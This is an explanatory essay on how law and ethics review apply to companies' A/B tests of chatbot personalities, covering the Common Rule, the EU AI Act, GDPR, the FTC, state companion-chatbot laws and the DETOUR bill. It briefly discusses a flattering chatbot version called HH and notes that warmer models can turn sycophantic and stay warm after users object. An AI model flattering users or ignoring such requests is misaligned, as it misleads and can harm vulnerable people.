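The main US federal rules for research on human subjects are called the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) based them largely on *The Belmont Report*, and 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same text in 1991. The rules cover only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

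Auburn University's *45 CFR 46.102 Human Subject Research Definition* reproduces the regulation's two key definitions. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains either identifiable private information or data through intervention or interaction with that individual. A later revision reworded the definition of a human subject but kept the definition of research.

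Making a chatbot warmer is an intervention, so the users in an A/B test fit the Common Rule's definition of human subjects. A company can still argue that it isn't doing research because it only wants to choose a version. That argument gets weaker if the company publishes its findings, as Facebook did. Companies usually don't need the argument, because the rule doesn't bind them unless they receive federal money.

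When research is defined by its purpose, a company that plans to share its test results is more likely to count as doing research than one that runs identical tests and keeps the results secret. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason not to publish.

The funding condition has exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration requires IRB review of clinical studies of medical devices, whoever funds the studies. A chatbot that treats depression can count as a device, but a company may be able to avoid these rules by selling much the same chatbot for "wellness". Since 2002, Maryland has applied the federal rules to all research on people in the state. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook's experiment on emotions had broken this law. The law might not cover purely internal product tests, because they may not meet the federal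 definition of research.

### Two trials that went through review

WCG, a commercial review board, gave OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joint approval for Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT's voices. Participants explicitly agreed to have their conversations analysed, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the data to the university. The team watched for extreme use throughout, but saw none. The consent form and every survey included sources of mental health support.

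A few months later, OpenAI tested the flattering version HH on its users. In its published accounts of the test, OpenAI mentions expert testers but no ethics review board. If the test reached 1% of ChatGPT's users, as assumed earlier, it involved about 5,000 times as many people as the reviewed trial.

Commercial boards have a conflict of interest because they earn fees from the organisations whose research they review. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office sent three of them a fictitious trial of a surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. A company that can choose its board could keep looking until it finds a lenient one.

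Kirk and colleagues got approval for their trials of relationship-seeking chatbots from both the Responsible Research Process at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute. Britain has no general law that requires ethics review of psychological research on adults who can consent, but universities and funders normally insist on it. Members of the team worked at both institutions, so neither reviewer was a complete outsider, but at least each could object to something the other had missed.

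Independent review does little good if the reviewer can't refuse a study, and the University of Zurich's ethics committee had no power to refuse the Reddit experiment. Ethics boards also rarely publish their deliberations, so outsiders can't tell how much a review changed a study.

### Laws that reach companies

Several laws apply to chatbot companies whether or not they take public money. Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act are the only provisions in the table written with experiments in mind.

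| Law | Applies since | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Harmful AI systems, in a test or on sale |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | August 2026 | Experiments, but only with "high-risk" systems before launch |
| General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | Personal data, in experiments and finished products |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | 1938, for unfair or deceptive practices | Business practices, usually after the harm |
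| New York's companion chatbot law | November 2025 | The finished product |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | The finished product |

The AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so a university that builds its own steered chatbot for a trial may be exempt. Companies have a narrower exemption for testing before a product goes on sale, which does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

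### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and distort their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Because the ban covers the use of a system as well as its sale, it can apply to a version that only 1% of users receive.

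Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion can be the aim or the effect, but must go beyond "lawful persuasion", so a company can't avoid the ban simply by showing that it meant no harm. A related ban covers manipulation and deception. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as an example.

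The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies less clearly to a version that is merely too warm or flattering. A chronic psychotic illness can count as a disability, but neither loneliness nor a man's first suspicion that strangers are following him fits easily into any of the three categories. A regulator would also have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to find out whether it is, but Article 5 doesn't require companies to run them.

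### The EU's rules for testing on the public

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets companies test high-risk systems on the public before launch, under conditions that resemble ethics review. The company must write a testing plan and submit it to a national regulator. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit permission. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six. The company must also protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and report serious incidents.

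Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, participants must agree before a test begins. The company has to tell them the test's nature, objectives and expected duration, whom to contact, and that they may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. They also get a dated copy of their consent. These requirements are much stronger than agreement to terms of service, and they would make it hard to run a study like the eight weeks of covert persuasion, whose designers hid its subject. But Article 61 only requires the company to disclose "possible inconvenience" and doesn't explicitly mention possible harm to participants' health.

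Most chatbot experiments fall outside both articles, which apply to high-risk systems. These include software for hiring staff or grading students, but not ordinary companion chatbots. A voice chatbot that infers emotions from how a user sounds could qualify, and so could a therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device. Even then, the articles cover testing before launch, so they are poorly suited to experiments in which a company tries a new personality on a chatbot's existing users.

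The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices and did not postpone either article. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a company could argue that the testing rules do not cover any systems.

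### Data about users' health

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a special justification to process health data, such as the person's explicit consent or a research exemption with safeguards. The EU's highest court has interpreted sensitive data to include information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, so a program's guess that a user may be manic probably counts as health data.

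This protects users, but it can also discourage companies from looking for harm. A company testing two versions needs no health data to compare how often people return, but it almost certainly needs health data to compare signs of psychosis in the two groups' conversations. The easiest test to run lawfully is therefore the one that reveals least about harm. Companies can solve this by asking for explicit consent to safety monitoring, though people who are becoming paranoid may be especially likely to refuse.

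Before processing health data on a large scale, a company must also assess the risks to the people concerned, and consult a regulator if it can't reduce a high risk. This is probably the closest that European law comes to requiring review of an ordinary chatbot test. But the company does the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it.

So far, regulators have mostly used data protection law against finished products. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly because it lacked adequate age checks. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, also concentrates on products. Its researchers tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and found gaps in how EU law protects people who form relationships with chatbots.

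### American consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Users can hardly avoid a test they don't know about, so a dispute over a secret test of a flattering chatbot would mainly be about the injury. That injury would be hard to prove if the company had recorded only ratings and visits. In 2014, a privacy group complained to the FTC about Facebook's experiment on emotions, but the agency never brought a case over it.

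In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. The answers could lead to enforcement, but the inquiry sets no rules for experiments.

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts and to publish it. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break, at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law requires crisis referrals and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human.

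Neither law mentions experiments, but both set a minimum that every version of a product must meet. A company couldn't switch off its crisis protocol for half its Californian users to test whether the protocol works, but it could still compare two forms of help, as Koko did.

### The DETOUR bill

US senators have tried to regulate companies' experiments directly. Senator Mark Warner's office announced the latest version of the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (2023). Warner had introduced similar bills in 2019 and 2021, according to The Record's *Senators take another shot at cracking down on ‘dark patterns’*. Congress passed none of them.

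The full text of the last version is in AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023). The bill would have applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period. It covered behavioural or psychological research that used interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. For such research, companies would have had to:

- get each user's express consent, for which acceptance of the terms of service would not count;
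- tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days, and let them leave;
- tell the public at least every 90 days about any of this research that aimed to increase engagement or sales;
- set up an independent board with the power to approve, change or reject each study, and report its members' pay and conflicts of interest to the FTC.

The definition of research might not have covered the test of HH. OpenAI could have said that it designed HH to be more helpful, and that any effect on users' emotions was incidental. The 2019 bill's definition, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *The DETOUR Act* (2019), was far broader. It included any study of people's "overt or observable actions", so OpenAI would have needed consent both to test HH and to find out whether people understand bullet points better than paragraphs. A definition based on likely effects would work better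 than either. It could cover, for example, any version that changes how a chatbot expresses affection, agrees with users or responds to distress.

The size threshold would have exempted many companion apps, whose users may be lonelier than ChatGPT's. The 2023 bill also ruled out consent from anyone under 17. That would have stopped large companies both from experimenting on teenagers' emotions for profit and from testing whether a less clingy chatbot would make teenagers feel better.

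The independence of the 2021 bill's review board was also doubtful, because the company would have appointed the board. Senator John Thune's office (2021) called it an "internal Independent Review Board". Reporting members' pay to the FTC would have helped, but the members would still have depended on the company for their positions.

American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objects that the bill would have massively extended the FTC's authority. This criticism is strongest against the bill's ban on interfaces that impair users' "autonomy, decision-making, or choice", which could cover many designs. Congress could drop that ban and still pass the rules on experiments.

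### Company boards, public registers and outside access

Companies can review their experiments even when no law requires it. After the controversy over its experiment on emotions, Facebook set up an internal review process, which its employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva described in 2016. Google DeepMind has an ethics committee for research on human behaviour. But such committees may see only projects that employees regard as research, and a product team may not regard its A/B test as research.

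No major AI company appears to have published rules on which experiments on its chatbot's users need ethics review, who reviews them and when users must consent. Publishing such rules would make it easier to hold a company to them. For example, Fortune could not have pointed out that HH broke OpenAI's policy on flattery if OpenAI had not published its Model Spec.

A public register of tests would help people find out whether a company had experimented on them. Someone whose chatbot suddenly started calling them a genius, for example, could learn that they might have been in a test. The EU already requires companies to register tests under Article 60, and the European Commission's *Annex IX* sets out the information they must provide and keep up to date. But by default, only regulators can read the entries. Companies may fear that if the register were public, competitors would learn their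 plans and participants would know what to look for. Publishing entries a few months after each test ended would reduce both problems.

Independent researchers could check more if they had the results as well. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, and the detailed rules list A/B test results as an example of such data. This access covers chatbots only if regulators have designated them as very large platforms or search engines. To protect users' privacy, a company could often tell researchers how many people in each arm of an experiment showed signs of crisis, instead of sharing their conversations.

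### Objections to review

Companies may reasonably object that sending every A/B test to a committee would be too slow for software that changes constantly. The Common Rule already has lighter procedures for low-risk research, and a company could similarly let formatting tests go ahead without review, have one trained reviewer check small changes of tone, and send only major changes of personality to a full board. A one-week review of each of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would have added at most five weeks of delay over about a year. Companies would also need permission to make emergency changes before review, so that OpenAI, for example, could have toned down HH without waiting a week for a board's approval.

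Another objection is that review would push companies to release changes untested. If a board must approve tests but not releases, a company can avoid the board by giving a new version to everybody at once. The DETOUR bill had this weakness because it regulated research but not releases. A better rule would require the same review of a new version whether 1% of users or all of them will get it.

Tests that track only ratings and return visits rarely detect harm, so vulnerable users would also lose little if review discouraged such tests. Review should therefore be quickest for tests that measure harm and don't give anyone a version of the AI the company suspects is worse than the current one.

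Boards may also lack the expertise to judge these experiments. Members used to drug trials and questionnaires may not know that making a model warmer can also make it more sycophantic, or that a steered chatbot may stay warm even after a user asks it not to be. Companies could share a specialist board that includes engineers, psychiatrists and people who have had psychosis, and pay for it through a common fund so that no member depends on a single company. Such a board might be hard to staff, because many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies or want to. Board members without that background can still ask what the company will measure, who will notice if a participant gets worse, and whether anyone has the authority to stop the test.
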